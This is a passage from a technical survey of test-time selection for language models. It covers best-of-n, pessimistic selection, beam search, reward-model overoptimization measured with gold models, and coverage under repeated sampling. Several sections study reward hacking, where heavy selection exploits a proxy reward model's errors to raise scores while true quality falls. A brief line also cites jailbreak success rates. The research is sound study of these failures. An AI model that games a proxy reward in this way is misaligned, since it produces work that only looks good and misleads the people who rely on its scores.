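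Ignoring logarithms and constants, the two terms balance when $n$ is near $(C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, which gives a shortfall of about $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$. With $C=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this is a shortfall of 0.22 at about 460 candidates. The smallest shortfall that any method can guarantee scales as $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, which is 0.1 here. These figures come from scaling rates and don't predict how a particular system will perform, but they show that in the worst case, no choice of $n$ makes best-of-n as good as the best possible method.

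However, best-of-n matches the optimal rate if the ratio $\pi^*(y)/\pi(y)$ is never much larger than its average. This condition holds when answers are either right or wrong and $\pi^*$ is the generator's distribution restricted to correct answers, because the ratio is then $1/p$ for every correct answer, where $p$ is the generator's probability of answering correctly. The gap between best-of-n and the optimum should therefore matter more for qualities that come in degrees, such as how sound a proof is.

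### Pessimistic selection

Huang and colleagues' alternative to best-of-n separates two jobs that $n$ does at once, finding good outputs and limiting trust in the evaluator. A new setting $\beta$ takes over the second. The method, which they call InferenceTimePessimism, works as follows:

1. Draw $n$ candidates and find the cutoff $\lambda$ for which the weights $w=\max\{0,(s-\lambda)/\beta\}$ average 1.
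2. Go through candidates one at a time and accept each with probability $w/M$, where $M$ is the largest weight any score could receive.
3. Return the first accepted candidate.

Suppose a third of the generator's outputs score 0, a third score 0.5 and a third score 1. With $\beta=0.5$, the cutoff is 0 and the weights are 0, 1 and 2, so the system returns an output scoring 0.5 a third of the time and one scoring 1 two-thirds of the time. With $\beta=1/6$, the cutoff rises to 0.5 and the weights become 0, 0 and 3, so the system always returns an output scoring 1. A larger pool brings the results closer to these proportions but doesn't shift the selection further towards extreme scores.

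This is called pessimism because it limits how far a high score can raise the probability of an output that the generator rarely writes. With $\beta$ set to about $\varepsilon/\sqrt C$, the method matches the universal limit up to a constant factor. For any fixed $\beta$, the guarantee also holds for any number of samples, though actual performance can still drop if it started above the guaranteed level. In practice, $C$ and $\varepsilon$ are unknown for a new problem, so $\beta$ needs tuning.

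In the experiments, Huang and colleagues drew about 20,000 responses per question from small open models and compared the two methods at 8,192 candidates. The table shows the change in Phi-3-Mini's accuracy on GSM8K relative to a single response.

| Evaluator | Best-of-n | Pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% ± 1.1 | +0.9% ± 0.9 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1% ± 1.1 | +5.6% ± 0.9 |
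| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1% ± 1.0 | +12.0% ± 0.9 |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1% ± 1.0 | +12.4% ± 0.9 |

Only the weakest evaluator made best-of-n worse than a single response, and with that evaluator the pessimistic method prevented the loss but gained little. With the two strongest evaluators, best-of-n did just as well as the pessimistic method. On competition mathematics and on science and mathematics exam questions, the pessimistic method often had the better average, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison favors the pessimistic method, because it uses the best $\beta$ for each case while best-of-n always uses all 8,192 candidates. A smaller, well-chosen $n$ would have avoided some of the loss. Huang and colleagues attribute the small differences to the right-or-wrong scoring of these tasks, for which their theory predicts that best-of-n is nearly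 optimal.

### Does a wider beam select worse steps?

Beam search selects from a pool at every step, and *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* analyzes one such selection. In its model, one of the $n$ candidates is correct, its quality is higher than that of the others by $\Delta$, and every score contains independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$.

The correct candidate gets one draw of noise. The best of the $n-1$ wrong ones gets the largest of $n-1$ draws, which is worth about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}$. This bonus equals the quality gap when the pool has

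$$\hat n=1+\exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

candidates, which the paper calls the maximum useful pool. For $\Delta/\sigma=2.33$ it is about 16. If $k$ surviving prefixes each get $k$ continuations, a pool of 16 corresponds to a beam width of 4. Halving the noise would raise $\hat n$ from 16 to more than 50,000, so a better evaluator extends the useful range enormously.

The model doesn't support the paper's further claim that search is expected to degrade performance beyond $\hat n$. The best wrong candidate's inflated score means that the correct one often loses, but picking a candidate without looking at the scores does even worse. Whenever a wrong candidate wins, swapping its noise with the correct candidate's would make the correct one win, because it would then have both the winning noise and a higher quality. Both arrangements are equally likely, so the correct candidate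 wins at least as often as any given wrong one.

This argument works for any pool with correct and wrong candidates and for any shape of noise, as long as all candidates draw theirs independently from the same distribution. The top-scored candidate is never less likely to be correct than a random one. For $\Delta/\sigma=2.33$, numerical integration gives these probabilities of choosing the one correct candidate:

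| Pool | Random choice | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 95% |
| 16 | 6% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 19% |

The last column falls because the model adds only wrong candidates to the pool. If the generator instead produces correct steps at a constant rate, a larger pool contains more correct candidates as well as more wrong ones. With equal normal noise, the share of correct candidates then rises steadily with the score, and accuracy never falls as the pool grows. The paper's formal bound on the probability of a wrong selection doesn't show that larger pools reduce accuracy either, because the bound reaches 1 at $\hat n$ and so guarantees nothing there.

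A real decline in accuracy requires a different kind of scoring error. If the noise has the same heavy-tailed distribution for all candidates, the highest scores are mostly luck, and accuracy can rise and then fall back towards that of a random choice. Accuracy can fall below that level only if the errors favor wrong candidates, for example because their scores have a wider spread, as in the two-curve example, or because the evaluator systematically prefers some type of mistake. The assumption that scoring errors are independent is also doubtful, since two candidates with the same plausible mistake will probably receive the same inflated score.

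The paper's experiments used 5,975 questions from MR-BEN in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. Three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters ran beam search with two evaluators. One was the generator's own perplexity, which is lower for text the generator assigns higher probability, and lower perplexity counted as a better score. The other was a 7-billion-parameter PRM from the Math-Shepherd project.

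| Generator | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | PRM, width 1 | PRM, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% ± 1.0 | 71.4% ± 1.5 | 71.7% ± 1.2 | 75.1% ± 1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% ± 1.3 | 54.3% ± 3.4 | 59.2% ± 1.7 | 65.4% ± 2.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% ± 1.6 | 38.5% ± 2.7 | 42.3% ± 2.7 | 51.2% ± 3.7 |

The PRM helped all three generators and perplexity helped none, which is good evidence that the choice of evaluator matters more than the width of the beam. The evidence that perplexity lowered accuracy is weaker, because Llama's drop of 5.4 points is about 1.5 times its combined standard error and Mistral's is smaller relative to the noise. If the drops are real, they indicate that selecting by perplexity favors wrong steps, perhaps because those steps are fluent and generic. Equal random noise would have left accuracy flat, which is the result Qwen showed.

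To show the mechanism, the paper examines 25 biology questions that Mistral answered correctly with one sample but incorrectly with a beam of four. The wrong solutions consistently had better perplexity scores. But beam search selects for better scores whether it succeeds or fails, so the comparison should also include questions that the wider beam corrected. The score margins are more useful. In 44% of 2,770 selections on biology questions, the top two candidates were less than 0.1 apart, and in one case the search dropped a correct path over a difference of 0.009. Margins that small suggest that the evaluator hardly distinguishes between the candidates, and checking for them doesn't require an answer key.

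The PRM was still improving results at width 4, the largest width tested, so the experiment never reached the predicted turning point. One run on one subject at that width took about a week on one GPU. The paper also suggests, without testing it, that a system could subtract the expected noise bonus from the winning score. Subtracting the same amount from every candidate in a pool doesn't change their order, so the correction could help only when a search compares winners from pools of different sizes.

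### When pruning has a guarantee

*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines whether tree search can beat best-of-n in principle. To see the potential advantage, suppose an answer takes 20 steps and the generator has a 50% chance of getting each one right. A complete sample is correct about once in a million ($2^{20}$) attempts, but a search that could recognize the right prefix after every step would need only a few samples per step.

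He and colleagues express this with two coverage coefficients. The token-level coefficient is one divided by the probability of the correct next token, or 2 in this example. The sequence-level coefficient is the product of the token-level coefficients over all steps, about a million here. Guarantees for best-of-n depend on the sequence-level coefficient, which can grow exponentially with the length of the answer.

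Their beam search ranks prefixes by the generator's own probabilities and uses a reward model only to choose among the finished answers. It has no direct access to the probabilities, so it estimates them by drawing $N$ next tokens from each prefix and counting how often each one appears. This creates another winner's curse, because any token drawn once gets an estimated probability of $1/N$, however rare it is. A large vocabulary contains many rare tokens, and prefixes ending in them can push the correct prefix out of the beam.

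He and colleagues prove that this can make ordinary beam search need many samples. If the token-level coefficient is $C$, then for some generators, beam search with $C^2/16$ samples per prefix loses the correct answer at least half the time. For $C=50$, where the correct token has a probability of 2%, that is 156 samples. They fix this by discarding any token whose estimated probability is below a threshold before ranking the prefixes. For a fixed answer length and required accuracy, the number of samples needed then grows roughly in proportion to $C$ instead of $C^2$.

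The improvement does not remove the reward model's errors. The guarantee for the complete method still multiplies the reward error by a coefficient for the whole path, so only the computation needed for the search avoids exponential growth. A version that picks the final answer without a reward model avoids this term. He and colleagues report that their method did better than best-of-n and majority voting on hard instances and was more robust on longer answers.

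But the guarantee depends on a strong assumption, called prefix competitiveness. At every depth $t$, the generator must give the correct prefix a probability at least $e^{\kappa t}$ times that of any other prefix of the same length, for some positive $\kappa$. Because this includes prefixes that differ from the correct one only in their last token, the correct token must be the likeliest at every step, and greedy decoding with exact probabilities would find the answer without any search. The theorem shows how to find that path efficiently when the probabilities have to be estimated from samples. It doesn't cover problems where the generator's likeliest token is wrong at some step, which is where search could help most.

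He and colleagues also show why they need the assumption. Without it, there is a generator for which a beam of one prefix loses the correct answer at least three-quarters of the time, however many samples are drawn. More sampling gives a better estimate of the generator's probabilities, but this generator gives the wrong path a higher probability.

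## Experiments in which the true reward is known

Whether a large pool of candidates does harm depends on how good its highest-scoring members really are. For a real evaluator, researchers have to measure this, which requires a very large number of true rewards. Grading 10,000 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, for example, would take ten million human judgments. Researchers avoid collecting so many judgments either by using a large reward model in place of human judges or by using tasks with known answers.

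### A model in place of the judges

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced the first approach. They call the stand-in a *gold* reward model, and its score counts as the true reward by definition. The design has three steps:

1. The generator writes pairs of answers to a set of prompts, and the gold model scores them. The higher-scoring answer in each pair counts as the preferred one.
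2. The researchers train a smaller reward model, the proxy, on these preferences, just as they would on human ones. The proxy never sees the gold scores.
3. For new prompts, the system draws $n$ answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score, which the gold model then grades.

One large pool of $N$ answers per prompt is enough to estimate the result for every smaller $n$. The researchers sort the pool by proxy score. In a random subset of $n$ answers, the answer with rank $i$, counting from the lowest score, comes out on top with probability

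$$P_i=\binom{i-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{N}{n}.$$

With a pool of four and $n=2$, these probabilities are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The expected gold score of best-of-n is the average of the gold scores weighted by $P_i$. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) still uses this estimator, with pools of 256 answers.

### The 2022 curve

The gold model in the original study was the 6-billion-parameter reward model OpenAI built for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and the main generator had 1.2 billion. Gao and colleagues created 100,000 comparisons, trained the proxies on 90,000 and kept the rest for validation. They scaled the gold scores so that the generator's outputs had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

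As $n$ grew, the average gold score of the selected answers rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the results fit

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement and $\beta$ determines how quickly the curve bends down. Gao and colleagues chose this formula when they had results only up to $n=1{,}000$. They then ran best-of-n with up to 60,000 candidates, and the formula predicted the new results well.

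The curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$, the peak is very broad in terms of candidates. Suppose it comes at $n=100$. The formula then gives these gains:

| Candidates | Share of the maximum gain |
|---|---|
| 10 | 86% |
| 100 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 92% |
| 60,000 | 56% |
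| 5.2 million | 0% |

If a real evaluator follows this curve, choosing an $n$ that is off from the best value by a factor of ten reduces the reward only slightly. The larger waste is computation, because the last 14% of the gain takes ten times as many candidates as the first 86%.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mostly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, since ordinary random noise would not make the score fall. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the proxy will keep rewarding length after it stops helping. This is their interpretation of the $\beta$ term, and they did not test it separately.

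### Larger proxies, more data, larger generators

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores and lost less to overoptimization. Both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size, so Gao and colleagues could predict the peak gold score for a given size.

More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data helped much less than adding new data. Averaged over proxy sizes, the validation loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes, and 0.655 after one pass through 8,000, compared with 0.693 for guessing. There was also weak evidence that two proxies with the same validation loss are equally robust to selection, whether they reached that loss through their size or their data.

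Gao and colleagues compared generators with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with better answers and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Using the more capable generator therefore did not expose the proxy's errors sooner. They tested only these two sizes, both small by current standards.

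### The same proxies under reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues also trained the generator by reinforcement learning against the same kind of proxy. The gold score again rose and fell, but a different formula fit better:

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to reach overoptimization. Some of the change it makes to a generator is unrelated to reward. A KL divergence that is safe for one method therefore can't be used to judge what is safe for the other.

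The two methods look much more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning had the larger gap between the two scores at first, but its gold score peaked higher. Adding a penalty for divergence during training did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, and had much the same effect as stopping training early.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's judgments of summaries instead of a gold score, so the pattern does not depend on one gold model.

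### How much selection the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Their theory starts from a large set of possible answers whose true rewards are independent and normal, with standard deviation $\sigma$. The data consist of $M$ comparisons between pairs of answers, and any given prompt makes a share $p$ of all answers suitable. If selection may use at most $K$ nats of KL divergence, the average gain over the generator is at most

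$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The bound combines a limit set by the divergence with one set by the data. With a divergence of $K$ nats, no method can raise the average of a normal reward by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, however good its information. The second limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The best possible selection is therefore the best of about $2pM$ normal draws, which raises the average reward by at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(2pM)}$.

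Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a proxy that come close to this limit. They compare every pair in a set of about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, which reveals the full ranking of the set. The achievable gain has the term $\ln(p\sqrt{2M})$ where the limit has $\ln(1+2pM)$. When the data and the divergence budget are both large, the two bounds differ by a factor of at most about $\sqrt2$.

They conclude that $K$ should grow like $\ln(pM)$, because selecting less forgoes some of the possible gain and selecting more risks exploiting the proxy's errors. For best-of-n, $K$ is close to $\ln n-1$, so the number of candidates can grow roughly in proportion to the number of preference comparisons.

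The rule gives a growth rate, not a usable number. With $M=100{,}000$ and $p=1\%$, the limit in the upper bound corresponds to about 5,400 candidates and a gain of about $3.9\sigma$, while the limit in the construction corresponds to about 11 candidates and a gain of about $1.7\sigma$. The gains differ by more than a factor of $\sqrt2$ because $pM$ is still too small for the approximation to hold. In addition, $p$ stands for how well comparisons on some prompts carry over to others, and nobody knows its value for a real set of prompts.

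To test the effect of the amount of training data, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The proxies' training data contained up to 1,000 prompts from a public chat dataset, with 300 comparisons for each. The researchers drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 other prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any $n$. They repeated this for ten amounts of training data between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and fitted several curves to the peaks. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation that each curve explains, for the smallest proxy.

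| Peak gain grows with | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\ln M}$ | 0.992 |
| $\ln M$ | 0.990 |
| $\sqrt M$ | 0.803 |
| $M$ | 0.571 |

The results clearly rule out the two faster curves but hardly separate $\sqrt{\ln M}$ from $\ln M$. With noisy labels, $\ln M$ fitted the smallest proxy slightly better (0.954 against 0.951). With clean labels, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fitted the larger proxies better by a small but statistically significant margin. Growth was also slow when a third of the labels were wrong, and when Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-n with the exponential reweighting that is optimal for a given divergence. On the fitted $\sqrt{\ln M}$ curve, doubling the number of comparisons from 150,000 to 300,000 adds about three-quarters as much as doubling it from 600 to 1,200.

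These experiments test only part of the formula. Aouad and colleagues took the best $n$ for each amount of data, so their fits don't directly show how the gain changes with $K$. They also increased the amount of data by adding prompts, from 2 up to 1,000, so the benefit may come largely from the variety of prompts, and 300,000 comparisons on a handful of prompts could help much less.

The theory agrees with the 2022 curve under light selection, where the gain in both is proportional to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. Under heavy selection, the theoretical limit flattens while the measured curve turns down. They differ because the theory's proxy scores each answer by its expected true reward given the data, so an answer that no comparison covers gets only an average score. A trained network may instead give an unfamiliar answer a very high score. Too little data therefore limits the gain from selection,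 but the loss beyond the peak comes from how the network extrapolates.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

The true reward has to be measured to find its peak, because proxy scores can be high when it is low. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models with up to 405 candidates per prompt. The standard reward model scored its selected answers higher than the other two scored theirs, but the gold model scored the standard model's selections lowest.

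Some remedies, including HedgeTune and, in practice, pessimistic rejection sampling, therefore need true rewards for tuning. *Whether or Where?* (2026) describes Best-of-Tails, a method that estimates the shape of the upper tail from the scores themselves and adjusts how cautiously it selects based on that shape. This can work only to the extent that the shape of the tail indicates how reliable the top scores are.

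Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, look at the answers as well as the scores. Their method, *caution*, lowers the score of any answer that looks unlike the generator's usual output. It works as follows:

1. Collect ordinary answers from the generator to a set of training prompts. The answers need no labels.
2. Run them through the reward model and record its internal activations at one layer.
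3. Train a small second network, the predictor, to reproduce those activations from the text.
4. At selection time, subtract a multiple of the predictor's squared error from each candidate's reward score, and return the candidate with the highest result.

The predictor is accurate on the kind of text it has seen and less accurate on other text, so its error measures how unfamiliar a text is. Reinforcement learning researchers have long used this error in the opposite way, as a bonus that encourages an agent to explore new situations.

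Yu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B as the generator and the answer key as the true reward. The evaluator was OASST, the reward model that also did worst in the experiments by Huang and colleagues. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on GSM8K prompts. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any $n$, followed by the accuracy at $n=512$.

| Test set | Reward score alone | Penalty alone | Both |
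|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, caution removed most of the decline and also beat the best accuracy that the reward model reached at any $n$, which a smaller, well-chosen $n$ could not have achieved. Picking the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model (middle column) did nearly as well as caution on GSM8K and better on the other two sets, so most of the benefit seems to come from avoiding a bad evaluator. The main results don't include majority voting, a natural comparison because it also favors what the generator usually writes.

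An example in the paper suggests that some of the gain may come from answers being in the required format rather than from better reasoning. The reward model's top choice among 1,000 answers was long and wrong, and it ignored the instruction to put the final number in a set format. The penalty moved that answer to rank 996 and put a short, correct, properly formatted one first.

Computing the penalty takes only two more passes per candidate through networks no larger than the reward model, and these can run in parallel with the ordinary scoring. The user also has to choose the penalty's weight. On GSM8K at $n=512$, accuracy was 72.5% with a weight of 0.2, 81.0% with 0.8 and 79.8% with the penalty alone, so a high weight was safe there. Larger predictors that reproduced the activations more closely gave somewhat lower accuracy, apparently because they also reproduced them well on unusual text.

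Caution requires a sample of typical answers in advance and assumes that the evaluator's worst errors lie outside that sample. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows why this assumption matters, using a model small enough that every probability can be calculated exactly. In one version, the proxy overrates bad answers that the generator rarely writes. As optimization increases, the true reward rises from 0.31 to 0.67 and then falls to 0.40. In the other version, the proxy overrates a common bad answer, and best-of-n lowers the true reward from the start. A penalty on unfamiliar answers addresses the first kind of error but would not help with the second.

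### Several evaluators instead of one

If different evaluators make different mistakes, a candidate that exploits one of them should get ordinary scores from the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this in the gold-model design with groups of five proxies. All five learned from the same data and differed only in their random seeds. The researchers compared three ways of combining the scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$:

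$$\text{mean}=\frac1k\sum_i r_i,\qquad \text{worst case}=\min_i r_i,\qquad \text{penalized mean}=\text{mean}-\lambda\cdot\text{variance}.$$

Suppose one candidate gets scores of 5, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and another gets 1.5 from every evaluator. The mean selects the first, 1.8 to 1.5, so a large error by one evaluator is enough to change the choice. The worst case selects the second, 1.5 to 1, and so does the penalized mean with $\lambda=0.5$, 1.5 to 0.52.

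Coste and colleagues ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 candidates, using a generator with 1.4 billion parameters, a gold model with 7 billion, and main proxies with 44 million. In half of the experiments, they reversed 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. At the largest $n$, the candidates chosen by the ensembles had gold scores up to about 30% higher than those chosen by the average single proxy with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. The plain mean showed overoptimization when the labels were noisy, but the worst case and the penalized mean showed none with either set of labels.

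The comparison at 12,500 candidates somewhat overstates the ensembles' advantage, because someone using a single proxy could have stopped at a smaller $n$. Still, ensembles need little tuning. Most reasonable values of $\lambda$ worked, and five members performed about as well as four, although three were noticeably worse.

An ensemble of five evaluators takes five times as much computation to train and run as one. This hardly matters with 44-million-parameter proxies, since all five together are less than a sixth of the generator's size, but it does matter when the evaluators are as large as the generator. Generating and scoring 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts for the measurements took about 700 hours on an A100, a data-center GPU. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists versions of an ensemble that need less computation. The members can share one network and differ only in their final layer or in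 small added modules, or the developers can average the weights of several trained models into one.

### When the evaluators share an error

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic. They trained reward models on human preferences and varied two kinds of random seed. Some models shared their pretraining and differed only in their training on preferences, like those in the study by Coste and colleagues. The researchers pretrained the others separately, each with a different seed.

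All the reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but two models with different pretraining disagreed about the best of 16 answers more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining made many of the same errors, and each tended to overrate answers that another had selected. On summaries of Reddit posts, answers selected by a single model beat the generator's ordinary output 85.3% of the time on average, according to a larger reward model. An ensemble of models that shared their pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and an ensemble of models pretrained separately raised it to 90%.

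Pretraining five models takes far more compute than fine-tuning one model five times, and it still did not remove errors that come from the data. When Eisenstein and colleagues used the ensembles for reinforcement learning, the share of chat answers written as lists grew from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%, and summaries doubled in length. All five models in the ensemble rewarded these changes, so there was no disagreement to penalize.

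An ensemble can be used without knowing true rewards or typical answers in advance, but its members must make different errors, which is hard to check without true rewards. The conservative rules also require scores on a common scale. Preference data determine only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so each reward model can add its own constant to all its scores for that prompt. These constants don't affect the ranking by mean score, but they can determine which member supplies the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a term to the training loss that keeps the scores centered near zero.

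### What a gold model misses

A gold model is itself a learned model with errors of its own. The appendix by Gao and colleagues gives an example with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 candidates, the proxy selected the correct answer, "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With 30,000 candidates, the proxy selected a statement about potholes letting water into a road, which the gold model scored at 0.55, so selecting from more candidates improved the answer by the study's own measure.

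If the proxy and the gold model overrate the same kind of answer, the experiment counts this shared error as a real improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may be substantially correlated, and all of theirs had the same GPT-3 architecture. Eisenstein and colleagues saw the effect directly when they evaluated generators trained with reinforcement learning. They used both a larger reward model trained on the same preference data and PaLM 2, a general Google model that had not seen those data, and PaLM 2's judgments revealed more overoptimization. The gold-model curves may therefore show the decline as later and milder than it is.

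Answer keys avoid this problem, so the GSM8K results for caution are easier to interpret, although the keys check only the final answer. The gold-model studies mostly used chat prompts and summaries. Their curves support a general pattern of rise and fall, but there is no reason to expect the same coefficients for mathematical reasoning, where an answer is either right or wrong.

Nearly all of these experiments also select among complete answers, while tree search selects at every step. Suppose a search draws four possible next steps, keeps the one with the highest score, and does this ten times. Each choice adds at most 0.64 nats of divergence, for a total of at most 6.4. Best-of-n would need about 1,600 complete answers to reach that total, while the search generates only about as much text as four. Even a small search can therefore apply strong selection, though this doesn't show that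 it would overoptimize, since equal divergence does not mean equal damage across methods. Step evaluators also have exploitable errors. *Whether or Where?* reports that, in a test called PRM-BiasBench, fluent steps can keep a high reward after their content has been corrupted.

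## Repeated sampling with automatic checkers

A *checker* is a program that accepts or rejects a finished answer, for instance by running unit tests on code. The generator keeps writing candidates until one passes, so the result depends on coverage and on how often an accepted candidate is correct.

### Coverage and how to estimate it

Suppose the generator solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt. All $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so coverage is

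$$1-(1-p)^k .$$

With $p=0.05$, coverage is 92% after 50 attempts and 99% after 90.

The formula applies to a single problem, and using the average $p$ of a whole test set gives figures that are far too high. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open Meta model, solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would cover 96% of them. They actually cover 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

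To estimate coverage, researchers draw $N\ge k$ samples for each problem, count the correct ones, $C$, and calculate what share of all possible groups of $k$ samples contains at least one of them:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}=1-\binom{N-C}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}.$$

They then average over the problems. If one of four samples is correct, three of the six possible pairs contain it, so the estimate for two attempts is 50%. Putting the observed rate of 1/4 into the first formula gives 44%, and on average that shortcut underestimates coverage. The estimator, which Mark Chen and colleagues used in a 2021 paper on code-writing models, is unbiased. But it can't extrapolate beyond $N$, and a problem with no correct samples counts as zero even if a later attempt would have solved it.

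### Thousands of attempts per problem

The best-known measurements come from Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024). *Large Language Monkeys* drew 10,000 samples per problem on GSM8K, MATH, CodeContests (programming competitions) and MiniF2F-MATH (theorems in Lean, a language whose proofs a program can check). It also drew up to 250 per problem on SWE-bench Lite, which asks a model to fix real GitHub issues. Coverage rose with the number of samples on all five benchmarks.

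| Task | Generator | One attempt | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 15.9% | 56% (250) |
| CodeContests | Gemma-2B | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000) |
| MATH | Pythia-160M | 0.27% | 57% (10,000) |

The best single-attempt system on SWE-bench Lite at the time solved 43%. More samples did not help everywhere. The Pythia models never solved a CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts.

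The SWE-bench result depends on a checker that a working programmer wouldn't have. The tests that decide whether a fix is correct include some written for the original human fix, which don't exist while an issue is still open. The 56% is therefore the share of issues for which the generator can write a fix that passes the tests, and a real system would need another way to identify that fix among the samples.

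That difference can be large in school and competition mathematics. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage of MATH rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. Brown and colleagues tried to select the correct answers by majority voting, best-of-n with a reward model, and voting weighted by the reward model's scores. Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy from any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Majority voting can't select a correct answer that appears once in a thousand samples, and the reward model did no better.

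Some of this coverage could come from lucky guesses. Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's solutions to GSM8K problems that had the right final answer, and found sound reasoning in 96. Three of the other nine were for a problem whose answer key was wrong. They checked reasoning only on GSM8K, with a fairly capable model. Many MATH answers are small whole numbers, so some of Pythia-160M's 57% coverage is probably luck.

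### Why coverage grows so slowly

On any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially. Yet in these experiments, the average over all problems improved much more slowly, roughly as a power of $k$. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, trace this to the very hard problems. Let $g(p)$ be the distribution of single-attempt success rates across problems. If it behaves like $A\,p^{\,b-1}$ near zero, the average failure rate for large $k$ is

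$$\int_0^1(1-p)^k g(p)\,dp\;\approx\;A\int_0^\infty e^{-kp}\,p^{\,b-1}\,dp\;=\;A\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, a constant once $b$ is fixed. Easy problems drop out of the average after a few attempts, and what remains comes from problems with $p$ near zero. To halve the failure rate, the system needs $2^{1/b}$ times as many attempts. That is twice as many if $b=1$ and ten times as many if $b=0.3$.

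Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed the exponential decline on individual MATH problems. Their explanation also fits an exception to the power law. In experiments on jailbreaking (getting a model to comply with harmful requests), every prompt worked on Llama 3 8B within the allowed number of attempts. Because no prompt was very hard, the average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

In principle, researchers can also use the distribution of success rates to predict coverage from fewer samples. On artificial data, Schaeffer and colleagues estimated $b$ with about a tenth of the error of ordinary curve fitting. The advantage is less clear on real data. Iyengar used a related method to forecast coverage of MATH and CodeContests at up to 8,192 attempts from only 32. The forecasts were off by 3.3 percentage points on average, compared with 2.6 for a fitted power law.

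Sampling from a second model helps only if that model solves problems the first one can't. The success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on MATH have a correlation of 0.80. Mixing the two adds 1.6 points of coverage, whereas Iyengar calculates that it would add 5 if their failures were independent.

### The ceiling set by false positives

Most checkers sometimes accept a wrong answer. Let $f$ be the share of wrong candidates that the checker accepts and $\tau$ the share of correct ones. Each attempt produces an accepted correct candidate with probability $\tau p$ and an accepted wrong one with probability $f(1-p)$. The probability that an accepted candidate is correct is therefore

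$$\frac{\tau p}{\tau p+f(1-p)} .$$

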